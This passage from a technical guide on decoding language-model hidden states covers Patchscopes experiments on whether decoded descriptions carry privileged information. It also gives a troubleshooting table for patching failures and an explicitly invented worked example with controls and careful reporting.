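Li and colleagues asked whether descriptions of hidden states convey privileged information, which is available from a model's internals but not from its input or ordinary prompting. On the attribute questions, giving Llama 3.1 8B only the source text worked better on average than Patchscopes and as well as a decoder fine-tuned to read hidden states. The gap between text alone and Patchscopes was larger in Ministral 8B, where they scored 0.68 and 0.27.

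The researchers then tested whether hidden states contain enough of the input to explain the correct answers. They trained a separate model, T5-Base, to reconstruct the source text from a single layer-15 state. The reconstructions were rough, and one changed a move to "Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into a move to the Emirates Stadium in the same year. When Llama answered questions from these reconstructions, it scored 0.44 on currencies, compared with 0.31 for Patchscopes, and 0.49 on athletes' sports, compared with 0.73. Imperfect reconstruction could therefore account for Patchscopes' accuracy on currencies, but not for all of it on sports.

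The most direct test used facts that only one of two models had been trained on. The researchers invented 72 people with six attributes each and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on texts about them. A model without this training then had to describe the fine-tuned model's hidden states. In the first version, the attributes matched what the names suggest, such as cricket for someone with a Pakistani name. The second version shuffled the attributes, and the third used made-up names and made-up answers such as "Zephyrball".

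| Attributes | Question | Text alone | Patchscopes | Fine-tuned decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Country | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | Country | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Made up | Country | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Plausible | Board game | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled | Board game | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Made up | Board game | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The fine-tuned decoder named 72% of countries when it could guess them from the names, and 3% when it could not. When the decoding methods were given states from the shuffled version, their outputs matched the original attributes better than the shuffled attributes the source model had learned. Li and colleagues suspect that Patchscopes scored 0.27 on shuffled board games by luck, because there are few common games and a match in any of 32 outputs could count.

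The zeros in the third version are weaker evidence than they seem. A model that has never encountered "Zephyrball" is unlikely to produce it from one vector, even if the vector encodes it. Fine-tuning may also have changed the source model's states in ways the other model couldn't decode.

The researchers also reversed the roles, so that only the reading model had learned the facts about the made-up people. Patchscopes still scored between 0.24 and 0.50. The reading model apparently got the name from the patched state and supplied the facts itself. Some of the correct answers may again be due to chance, since each attribute had at most ten possible values in this version.

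In ordinary patching, the same model produces and reads the state, so accuracy on known facts can't show whether an answer came from the patched state or from what the model already knew. Any claim that the state carries more than the subject's identity needs to be tested with an attribute that the source text sets and the model could not guess.

### Symptoms and what to test next

Many failures produce fluent text, so the kind of error is often the best clue to its cause.

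| Symptom | Likely causes | Next tests |
|---|---|---|
| Generic definitions, such as "a word used to refer to something" | Scale too high, or an adapter's bias dominates | Lower the scale without an adapter; with one, decode a zero vector and try a higher scale |
| Contradictory answers at different scales | Signal too weak at some scales, or no usable signal | Repeat with random vectors; check each description against new text |
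| Descriptions of "x", letters or variables | Placeholder contamination | Insert at layer 0, or change the placeholder |
| Fluent but unrelated text | Wrong norm, wrong layer index, or a direction the layer can't use | Copy the state back into its own position; measure norms; try same-layer patching |
| Repetition of the token that followed in the source text | Source layer too late | Compare with the logit lens; use an earlier source layer |
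| The usual answer, whatever the source text says | The model's own expectations | Change only the attribute in the source text |

Agreement between repeated descriptions suggests, but doesn't prove, that they come from the patched state. Pepper and colleagues decoded a state from a prompt about "propagating gradients back through a neural network" five times, and every description mentioned backpropagation, a word that wasn't in the prompt. A model with a strong default answer would be just as consistent, so a comparison requires repeating the five runs with an unrelated state.

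Pepper and colleagues use a hit rate to check descriptions of SAE features against the model's behaviour, which does not require a correct reference label. For the event-handling feature that untrained decoding described as a small hill, the existing label, "The assistant should complete a code snippet", scored 2%, while a trained adapter's description of event listeners and callback functions scored 100%.

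### An invented case from start to finish

This example and its numbers are invented. A researcher has a 32-layer model and wants to know whether the state at the last token of an athlete's name identifies the athlete. The source texts are short news sentences that don't mention the sport. The inspection prompt is "Which sport does x play? Answer:", and the researcher compares the probabilities of five sports whose names begin with different tokens.

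Before patching, the researcher copies several states back into their own positions, and the output doesn't change, so the code reads and writes at the same point. The median norm of the hidden states over 300 passages, excluding the first token, is 1.6 after layer 3 and 4.8 after layer 15. A state moved from layer 15 to layer 3 would therefore be three times as long as the median state there.

To select a setting, the researcher tests source layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 on 200 athletes. Each state is patched into layers 0, 3 and 8 at half, one and two times the native norm, and into its own layer unchanged. This gives 60 settings and 12,000 short passes. The best setting moves states from layer 15 to layer 3 at the native norm and scores 74%.

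**Reporting.** The researcher fixes that setting and runs it on 500 other athletes, along with the controls.

| Condition | Correct |
|---|---|
| Right state, layer 15 to layer 3, norm 1.6 | 68% |
| Same state at its original norm of 4.8 | 47% |
| Right state, layer 15 to layer 15 | 49% |
| Unpatched inspection prompt | 30% |
| Random vectors of norm 1.6 | 28% |
| States from other athletes, norm 1.6 | 24% |
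| Athlete's name typed into the prompt | 92% |

The score falls from 74% to 68%, as expected after choosing the best of 60 settings. With 500 athletes, the margin of error is about 4 points. The unpatched model always answers "basketball", which is right for 30% of the athletes, so the baseline is 30% rather than the 20% expected from guessing among five sports. Patching in the right athlete's state scores 44 points higher than patching in another athlete's. Rescaling raises the score by 21 points at this layer pair.

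The researcher also tries all 32 target layers and counts a success at any of them. The right states now score 94%, but states from other athletes score 70%. The gap shrinks to 24 points, so the higher score is weaker evidence that the decoding comes from the patched state.

As a final check, the researcher writes new source texts for 100 of the athletes that assign a different sport, such as "the tennis player" before the name of a basketball player. The model gives the athlete's usual sport in 58 cases, the assigned sport in 19 and another sport in 23. In the 58 cases, either the state still contained the usual sport, or the layers above layer 3 retrieved it once they had the athlete's identity. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

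The researcher therefore reports that the state after layer 15 identifies the athlete well enough for the model to name the sport in 68% of cases, compared with 24% for states from other athletes. The researcher does not claim that the state itself encodes the sport, and warns that decoding with this setting usually fails to recover a sport assigned by the text.
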